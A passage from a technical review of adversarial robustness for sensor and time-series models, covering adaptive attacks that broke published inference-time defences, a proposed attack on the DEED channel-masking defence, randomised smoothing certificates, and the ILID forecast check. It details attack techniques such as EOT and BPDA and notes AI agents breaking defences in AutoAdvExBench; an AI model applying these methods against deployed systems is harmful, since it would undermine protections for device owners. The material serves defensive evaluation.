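The last three rows matter more to an owner who cannot retrain a model, because they show defences protecting an ordinary model that fails on every attacked image without a defence. Score-based purification raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, although the best trained model in the table reaches 66.6% with no test-time defence. Purification also makes inference 176 times slower. A watch that needs 10 ms per forward pass would take about 1.8 seconds per decision, which is too slow for one label per second.

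The original tests failed for several reasons. The anti-adversary pushes each input towards the label the model already gives it, so it cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. It flattens the loss, which misleads attacks that rely on gradients or probabilities. Croce and colleagues used a query attack that sees only labels, with 10,000 queries per image, and got 66.6% both with and without the defence.

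Contrastive purification had a robust accuracy of 67.0% when its designers tested it on images made by running AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, on the undefended model. But much of that test set consisted of clean images, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails. Using the most damaging version of every image, whether or not it had fooled the undefended model, lowered the accuracy to 63.9%, and attacking the full defence with BPDA and EOT lowered it to 58.4%. The re-test processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512 to save memory, which may have weakened the defence.

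The closed-loop control paper claimed 50% accuracy under attack and argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues reproduced the original attack, which ignores the defence, and measured 34.5%. They then approximated the gradient by taking it through only the last forward pass of the defence, ignoring the optimisation before it. This cut accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD cut it to 5.6%.

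In the original results for self-supervised purification, FGSM was often a more effective attack than PGD, which is one of the warning signs. The re-test averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images the purification produced, and accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

### Low-precision votes, mixed inputs and random masks

Testing a defence against an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a sound result. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to get past all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

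One of them, EMPIR, seems well suited to cheap hardware. It takes a majority vote among three networks, one at full precision and two with activations stored in only 2 bits and weights in 4 or 2 bits. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy with a budget of 0.1, where colour values run from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against the average of the three networks' probabilities. This average only roughly approximates a majority vote, since two networks can outvote a very confident third, but the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of only 0.031. Accuracy at 0.1 can be no higher than that.

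Mixup inference uses a single network and blends each input x with other images sₖ:

x̃ₖ = 0.6x + 0.4sₖ.

Mixup Inference blends the input with other samples and averages the model's outputs over 15 such blends. Blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation to 60% of its size, and moving the input so far was also meant to disrupt what remained. In the original evaluation, accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker unaware of the defence and about 57% against an adaptive one, compared with 42.5% for the model alone. But that adaptive attack averaged perturbations computed separately. When Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside each step of PGD, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The defence therefore gained at most 1.4 points over the model alone, while using 15 times the computation.

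A third defence, ME-Net, is the closest to DEED. It discards a large random share of an image's pixels, fills the gaps by matrix estimation, and classifies the result with a network trained on such images. BPDA alone reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 35%, and averaging the gradient over 40 random masks cut it to 15%. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 32%, but the same architecture scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. ME-Net's network kept about 10% accuracy without the masking step, so part of the robustness came from training on masked images.

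Only one of the thirteen defences was for signals. It detects attacks on speech recognition by transcribing the beginning of a recording separately and checking that the text matches the beginning of the full transcript. Cutting the recording at a random point makes the check harder to predict. The attackers optimised their change to the recording for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and it also worked for cuts in between. They succeeded every time, and the typical size of the change needed rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 values.

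### Re-tests since 2022

Researchers still publish random and multi-view defences, and stronger attacks still reduce their scores. A recent example adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of a network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under ordinary PGD with 500 steps. Replacing the defence's method of combining predictions with a simple average during the attack reduced accuracy to 32.6%, EOT reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

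One of the defence's designers found a bug in the attackers' first version that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The attackers now save every adversarial example to disk and check it with a separate program, which is good practice for sensor studies too.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness can also make a defended system easier to attack, because an attacker can keep trying until a favourable draw comes up. This particularly affects sensors that produce a new label every second. Suppose a perturbation beats the defence on 5% of draws, and each second brings an independent draw. The chance of at least one success in a minute is then 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. One success is enough to set off a false alarm, but suppressing a real alarm for the whole minute would require success on all 60 draws.

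Much recent work on inference-time defences concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Few users have the resources to retrain it, so they are in a similar position to the owner of a sealed wearable. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) compares CLIP's internal representation of an image with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point the same way, the defence shifts the representation in that direction. This raised average accuracy across 13 datasets from 0.1% to 80.9% under a ten-step PGD attack and increased running time about fivefold.

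However, accuracy on Country211, a dataset of photographs labelled by country, was higher under attack (65.6%) than without an attack (16.5%). True worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. The attack probably raised accuracy because it pushed each image directly away from its correct label, which revealed that label to the defence. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks. They also report leading results against attacks that limit or avoid the flaw, and some robustness against adaptive attacks.

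Other CLIP defences have weakened under stronger tests. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that a 2025 defence has limited robustness against 100-step PGD. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences weaken sharply as the attack budget grows, because their designers tuned the correction strength for a narrow range of budgets. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have lowered the reported robustness of diffusion purification.

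Recent papers still differ in whether they test against attackers who know the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) attacks only the undefended model, on the grounds that attackers can download CLIP but don't know which defence is running. That may be true of a private server, but an attacker can buy a consumer device and study it. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claim to transfer attacks and leaves attackers who know the defence as an open problem. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests its defence with two adaptive attacks and uses the more successful one for its main result.

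Adaptive attacks are also becoming easier to produce. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to break 51 implementations of published defences, given only each defence's paper and code. The best agent broke 21%, and a later version of the study (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported 30% with Claude Opus 4. Models have improved a great deal since, so the share is probably higher now. This makes it harder to justify a defence that relies on attackers not bothering to adapt.

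The methods that have held up best also have drawbacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs and protects poorly against kinds of change not included in training, while certified smoothing needs a lot of computation and guarantees robustness only within small radii.

### Putting the signal processing inside the attack

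Sensor systems usually process a window of readings before passing it to the model, and a test that ignores this step can overestimate or underestimate robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* examines a network at CERN that helps operators line up crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. The input is a window of readings from two radiation monitors. The system subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and adds zeros at the front until the window is 630 steps long.

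Normalisation gives every channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Changing one normalised reading creates an input that no real signal could produce, and so does changing the zeros added as padding. The CERN team therefore included normalisation and padding in the attack. If N is the normalisation, P the padding and F the model, the attack searches for a change δ to the raw signal X that makes the output F(P(N(X + δ))) wrong.

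They also limited δ to realistic noise with two parts. One part affects both channels at once, as a fluctuation in the beam would, and the other affects each channel separately. The main test allowed 0.10 standard deviations for the shared part and 0.02 for the separate part.

The network's clean accuracy was 93.9% on 296 test windows. A naive attack, which perturbed the normalised input and ignored padding and normalisation, appeared to cut this to 9.5%. When the team ran the naive attack's adversarial examples through the real system, robust accuracy was 76.7%, so most of them didn't work or broke the limits. An attack that included the preprocessing gave 79.4% in both evaluations.

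Leaving out the preprocessing can also make a model look too robust. In a second attack library, an attack that could alter the padding gave 71.6%, but this rose to 91.9% on the real system, compared with 83.8% for the library's correct attack. The faulty attack had made changes that the system discards and missed others that would have worked.

Even the correct attack missed some adversarial examples. The real system's accuracy was 76.7% under the naive attack and 79.4% under the correct one, a difference of eight windows. The two libraries' results differed by 13 windows, although both ran PGD with the same settings. Counting a window as robust only if every attack failed on it would have given a more accurate estimate of robustness.

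The CERN study also tested an attack on a sequence of overlapping windows. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so an attacker cannot choose a separate change for each one. In a demonstration on one recording, a single change still turned a run of consecutive predictions from "aligned" to "partly aligned". If this holds more widely, averaging labels over a few seconds would give a wearable little protection.

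The study also provides a useful baseline for inference-time defences. Further training on adversarial examples raised the network's accuracy against attacks with a doubled budget from 39.2% to 57.8%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 94.3%, and the trained network needs no extra computation to run.

### Limiting the attacker to the recent past

A test can also limit how much of the stream the attacker sees. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues' INTARG, which targets power forecasts, uses only a rolling buffer of recent readings and attacks when the prediction interval is unusually wide.

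The factor of 2.42 reported for INTARG is relative to an attack that doesn't select which time steps to target, not to clean forecasts. The error is also measured only on the attacked steps, which INTARG selects because the forecast is uncertain there. Many of these steps fall at peaks in demand, where the model would probably make larger errors even without an attack.

The results for different budgets support this explanation. On household power data, raising the FGSM budget from 0.05 to 0.15 doubled the unselective attack's error, from 0.117 to 0.237, but raised INTARG's only from 0.253 to 0.297. Extending both trends back to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.06 for the unselective attack and 0.24 for INTARG, which suggests that much of INTARG's advantage comes from picking time steps that are hard to predict. The extrapolation is rough, and reporting the clean error on the same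 steps would settle the question.

INTARG's buffer is still a realistic limit, so tests of sensor defences should include an attacker bound by it as well as one who sees the whole window. If a defence withstands only the buffer-limited attacker, its protection comes from that attacker's lack of time, and a universal perturbation prepared in advance may get around it.

### A fair test of DEED

A fair test would let the attacker know everything about DEED except the random subsets it will draw for a particular window. The attacker would know the model, the channel ranking, the probability of keeping each channel, the number K of channels kept and the number of votes.

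The tester should first set limits on the attacker, who may alter at most m channels and change each reading by at most ε times that channel's standard deviation. On PAMAP2, which has 36 channels, m could be 4, 7, 11 and 13, close to the shares in Belkhouja's tests. The defender has to choose one K on clean data and keep it for every m. The attacker should try the m most critical channels, random sets of m channels, and all the channels of one device if it has no more than m.

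To go unnoticed, an attacker needs the vote and the prediction on the complete window to give the same wrong label, t. Let M(X, S) be the window with every channel outside the subset S set to zero. The attack then looks for the change δ that minimises

L(F(X + δ), t) + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ L(F(M(X + δ, Sᵢ)), t).

The first term pushes the prediction for the complete window towards t, the second does the same on average for the random subsets, and λ sets the balance between them. At every step the attacker draws n new subsets S₁, …, Sₙ, which is EOT applied to channels. Setting channels to zero doesn't block the gradient, so the attack needs BPDA only if another part of the system, such as rounding, blocks it. The attack uses the average loss in place of the majority vote, as the attack on EMPIR did.

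The attacker tries each of PAMAP2's 17 wrong labels and keeps the best result. With 30 subsets, 100 steps and 17 targets, this takes 31 × 100 × 17 = 52,700 forward passes per window, plus the gradient computations. That would be slow on a phone, but a small network on a graphics card can process many windows at once, and the attacker can prepare a universal version of the attack in advance.

The tester then runs DEED on the altered window several times, with new subsets each time. Next, the tester should run a transfer attack and a label-only query attack, in case the gradient attack has failed unnoticed. The tester can also check the attack by removing the distance limit. With 7 of 36 channels attacked and 8 drawn uniformly, 86% of the subsets contain an attacked channel, so an attacker who can set those channels to any value should nearly always succeed. If not, something is probably wrong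 with the attack.

The test must also copy the real device's processing, including whether DEED zeroes a channel before or after normalisation. After normalisation, a zero is the channel's average value. If DEED zeroes the channel before normalisation, the standard deviation is zero and the system has to divide by it.

DEED would probably lose much of its reported accuracy under an adaptive attack. An attack that averaged over random masks more than halved ME-Net's score, and DEED's model has never trained on masked inputs. However, DEED has one advantage over ME-Net, whose attackers could change every pixel. An attacker who controls only a few sensors leaves some subsets untouched and cannot change their votes.

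### What a robustness claim must report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first testing a random defence with its random choice fixed. If the attack fails even then, it is faulty. Together with the re-tests, this suggests a short list for defences on sensors:

- **Attacker:** what the attacker knows, which channels and how much of the stream they can reach, and the distance limit for each channel in physical units or standard deviations.
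- **Baselines:** clean and robust accuracy with and without the defence, and for an adversarially trained model where one is available.
- **Worst case per input:** the share of windows that survive every attack, including no change at all. If two attacks each fool 30% of windows, robust accuracy is 70% if they fool the same ones and 40% if they fool different ones.
- **Randomness:** how many draws the attack averaged over, how often it succeeds on new draws, and how often it succeeds within a minute of repeated attempts.
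- **Strength of the attack:** results for more steps and larger budgets, up to the point where further steps make no difference.
- **False alarms:** for a defence that rejects windows, the false rejection rate at the setting used under attack.
- **Cost per decision:** forward and backward passes, memory, time and energy on a named device, with the same settings that produced the accuracy figures.

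## Randomised smoothing with fixed masks

Adaptive attacks have beaten most inference-time defences, but randomised smoothing has a robustness guarantee that covers such attacks. DEED's vote over channel subsets does not. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority label, and calculates a certified radius from the size of the majority. The calculation doesn't depend on the attack, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the voting rule.

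### How noise produces a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier F and define a smoothed classifier G:

G(X) = the label c with the highest P(F(X + η) = c).

Here η is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every reading. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that F gives the top label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, G keeps its label under every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

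R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5.

The proof works because an attacker who changes the window by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. After a small move, the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, F's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and the top label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.933, a change of size 0.3 can lower the top label's share to 77% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a change of at least 0.6, which is the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

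The procedure estimates p because it cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. It first uses a small batch of noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top label, then counts how often F returns that label on n fresh copies. A standard statistical method converts this count into a bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α.

A confidence of 99.9% (α = 0.001) means that unlucky noise makes the procedure return too large a radius in at most 0.1% of runs. This 0.1% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. A watch that certifies one window per second could issue about 86 wrong certificates a day. Being 99.9% sure that all of a day's certificates hold would require dividing α by 86,400, which would shrink the radius for 100 unanimous copies from 1.50σ to 0.97σ.

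### What the forward passes buy

If all n copies agree, the best available lower bound is p = α^(1/n). The table shows the resulting radius at α = 0.001 and the running times for the example watch, which takes 10 ms per forward pass. These times exclude the small batch used to pick the label.

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Certified radius | Time on the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.708 | 0.55σ | 0.2 s |
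| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 10 s |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 17 minutes |

The procedure cannot certify anything with fewer than ten copies, because p stays below one half. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation but adds less than one σ. Disagreement also reduces the radius, from 1.50σ when all 100 copies agree to about 0.76σ when only 90 do.

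Raising σ enlarges the radius without extra passes, but the added noise obscures more of the signal. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

An engineer can certify a test set on a graphics card instead of having the device certify every window. The device then votes over fewer copies of each window and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 4% with 1,000. However, an attacker can force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie with a change inside the certified radius. In a fall alarm, an abstention could be as harmful as a wrong label.

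*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used only 20 noisy copies for its vote when testing attacks, and 200 for its certificates. Its measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points above its certified accuracy. That gap probably overstates how conservative the certificate is, because the measured figure counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and the attacks were transferred from a different model.

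### Adding masks to the noise

Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds however F was trained, so in principle an owner could smooth a sealed model. But an ordinary model was not trained on such noisy inputs, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly for this reason. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to their training data.

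Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) also add random masks in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*. During training, each window receives Gaussian noise and then a new mask that sets about a tenth of its time steps to zero, whereas DEED's masks hide whole channels. One version zeroes separate time steps and the other continuous stretches.

At inference, the method works as follows.

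1. Draw m masks once and keep them for all inputs.
2. Make a noisy copy of the window.
3. Apply each mask to the copy, run the model on the m results, and average the outputs.
4. Record the label with the highest average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n noisy copies, and calculate the radius from the label counts.

This takes m × n forward passes. Dong and colleagues use 5 masks and 1,000 noisy copies, so certifying one window takes 5,000 passes, or 50 seconds on the example watch. The device stores only one network.

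Averaging helps because the outputs under different masks vary partly independently. If each output has variance v and any two have correlation ζ, the variance of the average is

v · (1 + ζ(m − 1)) / m.

With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.6v. Suppose there are two labels, and the top label's lead over the other is normally distributed across noisy copies, with a mean equal to its standard deviation. The lead is then positive on 84% of copies. Cutting the variance to 60% of its original value raises this to 90% and increases the radius from 1.00σ to 1.29σ, ignoring sampling error. Averaging also makes errors more consistent on windows where noise usually makes the model err.

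Dong and colleagues keep the masks fixed so that the model always returns the same output for the same input, which they say the theorem they use requires. They reject dropout at inference, which disables random parts of the network, for the same reason. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows F to be random, so fresh masks would also be valid if their distribution didn't depend on the input. Fixed masks do make results reproducible, and they don't weaken security inside the certified radius, because the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows them.

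The method is only partly an inference-time defence, because it requires training the model once with noise and masks. A manufacturer could do this before selling a device, but the owner could not do it afterwards.

### Results on six datasets

Dong and colleagues ran their tests on a server with RTX 4090 graphics cards, using six single-channel datasets from the UCR archive. ChlorineConcentration contains sensor readings in three classes, SyntheticControl and CBF are simulated, and the three Cricket datasets contain motion data in 12 classes. The table gives results for the convolutional network InceptionTime at σ = 0.4, with the average certified radius before the slash and accuracy in per cent after it. The deep ensemble consists of five separately trained networks.

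| Dataset | Single network | Deep ensemble | Masked points | Masked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 / 59.5 | 0.361 / 61.7 | 0.532 / 58.5 | 0.540 / 60.4 |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 / 99.7 | 0.912 / 99.7 | 0.808 / 84.0 | 0.776 / 91.0 |
| CBF | 0.979 / 100 | 0.981 / 100 | 0.978 / 99.9 | 0.979 / 100 |
| CricketX | 0.814 / 83.1 | 0.862 / 84.6 | 0.862 / 84.4 | 0.874 / 81.5 |
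| CricketY | 0.776 / 83.6 | 0.806 / 82.8 | 0.795 / 80.5 | 0.786 / 80.5 |
| CricketZ | 0.825 / 83.1 | 0.836 / 84.6 | 0.840 / 83.8 | 0.855 / 83.8 |

The masks more than doubled the average radius on ChlorineConcentration, where the single network was weakest. They made little difference on CBF and the Cricket datasets, and reduced both radius and accuracy on SyntheticControl. On the Cricket datasets, the masks roughly matched the deep ensemble with about a fifth of the training time. Both methods need 5,000 passes per certified window, but the deep ensemble also needs memory for five networks.

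Results on the attention-based network MACNN were broadly similar. Masks generally lowered accuracy on the partly recurrent LSTM-FCN. Dong and colleagues attribute this to recurrent networks' sensitivity to missing values and advise using masks only with convolutional and attention-based networks.

The average radius is misleading here because it seems to include windows that the model labels wrongly. On CricketX at σ = 0.1, masked points gave 83.6% accuracy and an average radius of 0.240. The largest average on any dataset at that noise level was 0.248. If wrong labels counted as zero, the CricketX average could hardly exceed 0.836 × 0.248 = 0.207. This matters most on ChlorineConcentration at σ = 1.6, where the average radius reached 3.75 with 54.5% accuracy. That model may be giving most windows the same label, which would produce a large average radius even if the model were nearly useless.

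Some radii are also larger than the stated settings allow. The radius of 0.248 on CBF equals 2.48σ, but the maximum at 99.9% confidence is 2.46σ, even when all 1,000 copies get the same prediction. Dong and colleagues also use an older bound based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and their formula should give no more than about 2.03σ. *Position* (2025) also finds that bounds like Cohen and colleagues' perform better. The actual confidence level was probably below 99.9%. Comparisons between the methods are more reliable than the absolute radii because all the radii were calculated the same way.

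The single network had only 1,000 passes per window, a fifth as many as the ensembles. With 5,000 noisy copies, the largest radius it could certify would rise from 2.46σ to 2.99σ. When nearly all copies of a window agree, using the extra passes for more noisy copies would probably enlarge the radius more than masks do. Masks are more useful on windows where the copies disagree.

Dong and colleagues also attacked the models with PGD under an l2 budget. On ChlorineConcentration with a budget of 0.25, the attack succeeded against 98% of windows on an ordinary model, 55% on the single smoothed network, 35% on the deep ensemble and 24% with masked points. At a budget of 1.0, it succeeded against 84% with masked points. On CricketX at the same budget, the rates were 67% for the ordinary model, 32% for the single smoothed network and 33% with masked points, so the masks gave no protection beyond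 that of the noise. Dong and colleagues don't say whether the attack averaged its gradients over the noise. If it didn't, a stronger attack would probably succeed more often outside the certified radius.

### Moving the cost into training

A device that must produce one label per second can't run thousands of passes for each label. Han moves most of the computation into training by changing each input at random with one of five methods: occasional uniform noise, Gaussian noise, zeroed points, zeroed stretches, or smoothing. The slowest method added 14.07% to InceptionTime's training time, and inference still takes a single pass.

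However, Han reports only clean accuracy for these five single-method models, so the robustness of the defences behind the 14.07% figure is unknown. His six-network ensemble did well under attack. With the convolutional network ResNet18 on part of the UCR archive, it reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 66.8% under PGD, compared with 80.0% and 64.3% for adversarial training. The ensemble took 6.5 times as long to train as one undefended network, while adversarial training took 22 times as long, but the ensemble needs six passes per window.

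Han tested only white-box gradient attacks and reports none that average gradients over the random changes. This is a serious gap because Han's theoretical argument is that gradients computed under different random changes line up poorly, a problem that expectation over transformation was designed to overcome. The ensemble might remain partly robust to such an attack, since its robustness also comes from combining separately trained networks, but nobody seems to have checked.

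Han's Gaussian-noise network could also serve as the base of a smoothed classifier, because it was trained on noise with σ = 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 75.9%, against 82.3% for the undefended network. Running it on 100 noisy copies of an input would give a certified radius of up to 0.45 if it assigned every copy the same class.

### What an l2 radius covers on a sensor

A certificate is useful only if realistic attacks fall within its radius. On CricketX, the masked models' average radius of about 0.87 covers a change of 0.87 to one reading or 0.05 to each of the 300 readings. Han's attacks can change every reading by 0.1, an l2 distance of 1.73 over the window. An attacker who takes over a sensor and replaces its readings will usually cause a much larger change. Levine and Feizi's guarantee for a limited number of altered inputs is better suited to that attack.

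The radius also depends on where the system adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that smoothing a waveform and smoothing features computed from it give different guarantees. If a wearable adds noise after normalisation, the certificate covers changes to the normalised window. An attacker changes the raw signal, which also shifts the mean and standard deviation used to normalise it, so a given radius in normalised units has no fixed equivalent in metres per second squared.

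The distance between classes limits every l2 guarantee, and this is a particular problem on ChlorineConcentration. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found signals from different classes within an l2 distance of 0.3. A model can't classify both signals in such a pair correctly and certify a radius above 0.15 for each. If both studies scaled the data alike, the average radius of 0.54 in Dong and colleagues' results therefore suggests that the smoothed model mislabels many windows near a class boundary. With masked stretches, accuracy fell as the noise grew, from about 81% at σ = 0.1 to 60% at σ = 0.4.

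### A certificate on statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa try to avoid the l2 distance. In their framework, TSA-STAT, an altered signal counts as similar to the original if features such as each channel's mean, standard deviation and skewness stay close. Their certificate is a bound δ on how far the channel means can move without changing the prediction, and they state that bounds for other features follow from it.

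The procedure adds two kinds of Gaussian noise to the window, one centred on zero and one centred on a fixed offset for each channel. It runs the model on 5,000 noisy copies of each kind, or 10,000 passes in total. If the most common label differs between the two, the procedure declines to certify. Otherwise it calculates δ from the two largest vote shares, p₁ and p₂:

δ² = max over a of (2 / (a · S)) · B(p₁, p₂, a),

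where S is the sum of all entries of the noise's covariance matrix, a is the order of the Rényi divergence, and B depends only on a and the two shares.

According to the paper, the prediction then holds for every signal whose channel means lie within δ of the original's, but this cannot be true of a useful classifier. A motionless accelerometer and one shaking evenly about the same average have identical channel means, so the classifier would have to give "standing" and "running" the same label. The proof compares two noise distributions that differ by a constant offset in each channel. At most, it shows that the majority label survives such an offset, which a badly calibrated sensor would produce.

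The formula also seems to contain an error. If an engineer switches from metres to centimetres, every reading grows by a factor of 100, and δ should too. But S grows by a factor of 10,000, so the printed formula makes δ 100 times smaller. The standard expression for the divergence between two Gaussians uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which would give the right units. The procedure also uses the observed vote shares without a margin for sampling error, so its bounds have no stated confidence level.

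Belkhouja and Doppa report that about 28% of test windows in WISDM, the phone-accelerometer dataset, have a bound of at least 1. Given these problems, that figure is weak evidence of robustness. At 10 ms per pass, the example watch would need 100 seconds to compute each bound with 5,000 copies of each kind.

### A certificate under dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two signals under the best alignment of their time axes. An alignment π is a list of pairs (i, j) that match step i of one signal with step j of the other. It starts at the first step of both and ends at the last, and it never skips a step or goes backwards. The distance is

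DTW(x, x′) = min over π of √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² ),

where the sum runs over the pairs in π.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to certify anomaly detectors, which score each window and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The method replaces the score with the median score over 1,000 noisy copies of the window. If an attacker moves the window by an l2 distance r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original copies' scores. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 84th percentile is below the alarm threshold, no change of that size can cause a false alarm.

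The next step converts the l2 radius r into a DTW radius. It draws an envelope around the signal from the highest and lowest readings within w time steps of each point. By Keogh's lower bound, the DTW distance to another signal is at least the l2 size of the part of that signal outside the envelope. This holds for alignments that shift readings by at most w steps, and w was 4 in the main tests. Changes inside the envelope may add nothing to the DTW distance. The certified DTW radius is therefore zero unless r is greater than R, the largest l2 change that fits inside the envelope.

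This condition is hard to meet for signals that vary quickly. For the trace (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) with w = 1, R is about 8.7. Even with 1,000 unanimous copies, r exceeds R only if σ is above about 3.5, and noise that strong would nearly hide the spike.

When r is greater than R, Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius as √(M² + r² − R²) − M, where M is the largest room for change at any single time step. Their proof assumes that the attacker's smallest possible departure from the envelope occurs at only one step. A departure spread over every step, in proportion to the room there, is smaller and reduces the provable radius to r − R. For the spiked trace with r = 9, correcting the formula lowers the radius from 0.57 to 0.34.

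Some of the reported radii are also too large. A DTW radius obtained this way can't exceed the l2 radius it comes from, which is at most 1.23 for 1,000 copies and σ = 0.5. Liu and colleagues report maxima of up to 2.35 at these settings. The idea of the certificate is sound, but the radii need recalculating.

The method suits an owner who can't retrain, because it needs only the finished detector and a denoising step after the noise is added. Each window requires 1,000 passes plus denoising, which takes more than 10 seconds on the example watch. Liu and colleagues ran the method on an A100 graphics card and left classification to future work.

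The effect on ordinary detection varied widely. On a water dataset, the detector DeepSVDDTS kept its F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms, at 0.51, and the method certified 99.5% of windows. On credit-card data, the F1 score of another detector, COUTA, fell from 0.192 to 0.003, although the method certified 99.9% of windows.

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with changes of up to 1.0 in DTW distance. On telemetry from a Mars rover, its F1 score was 0.694 without a defence, 0.672 with ordinary smoothing and 0.784 with their method. On a single-channel UCR dataset, the corresponding scores were 0.084, 0.761 and 0.948. These gains probably come from the median and the denoising rather than the DTW certificate, because calculating a radius doesn't change what the detector outputs. A device could use the median and the denoising with far fewer copies if its owner gave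 up the certificate.

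## ILID: comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

ILID makes forecasts from several thinned-out versions of the same window and flags the window if the forecasts disagree. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed it for forecasts based on data from smart meters and other energy sensors, and describe it in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*. It is named after input length independence, the ability of some forecasting models to accept windows of different lengths. ILID needs only two to four extra runs per window, compared with the hundreds or thousands that randomised smoothing needs to certify one, but it gives no guarantee.

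They tested ILID on three such models. TimeGPT is a commercial model available only through a paid online interface, TimeLLM adapts an existing language model to time series, and TimesFM is a Google model that anyone can download. Models like these typically run on servers. A follow-up paper, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), places the forecaster at a local control centre because meters have too little computing power.

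The operator here cannot retrain the model. TimeGPT's customers have no access to its parameters. Even its owner would often need months of computation to add adversarial training, according to Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*.

### Splitting the window and comparing the forecasts

ILID checks each window as follows.

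1. Split the window into k interleaved subsamples. For k = 2, these are the odd-numbered and the even-numbered readings.
2. Make a forecast from each subsample.
3. Compute the Pearson similarity of every pair of forecasts and take the average.
4. Flag the window if the average is below a threshold τ.

The Pearson similarity of two forecasts a and b is

ρ(a, b) = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²),

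where ā and b̄ are their averages. It is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall in proportion and −1 if one rises whenever the other falls. A constant gap between them makes no difference, which matters because the odd and even readings come from different hours.

The table shows the split on eight readings, with a toy forecaster that repeats the latest change. The attacker has moved each of the last four readings by 2.

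| Window | Odd readings → forecast | Even readings → forecast | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 20, 22, 24, 26 → 28, 30, 32 | 21, 23, 25, 27 → 29, 31, 33 | 1 |
| Attacked: 20, 21, 22, 23, 22, 27, 28, 25 | 20, 22, 22, 28 → 34, 40, 46 | 21, 23, 27, 25 → 23, 21, 19 | −1 |

Like DEED, which checks for agreement across channel subsets, ILID relies on adversarial perturbations being fragile. An attacker tunes the perturbation to the full window, so it should affect each subsample differently.

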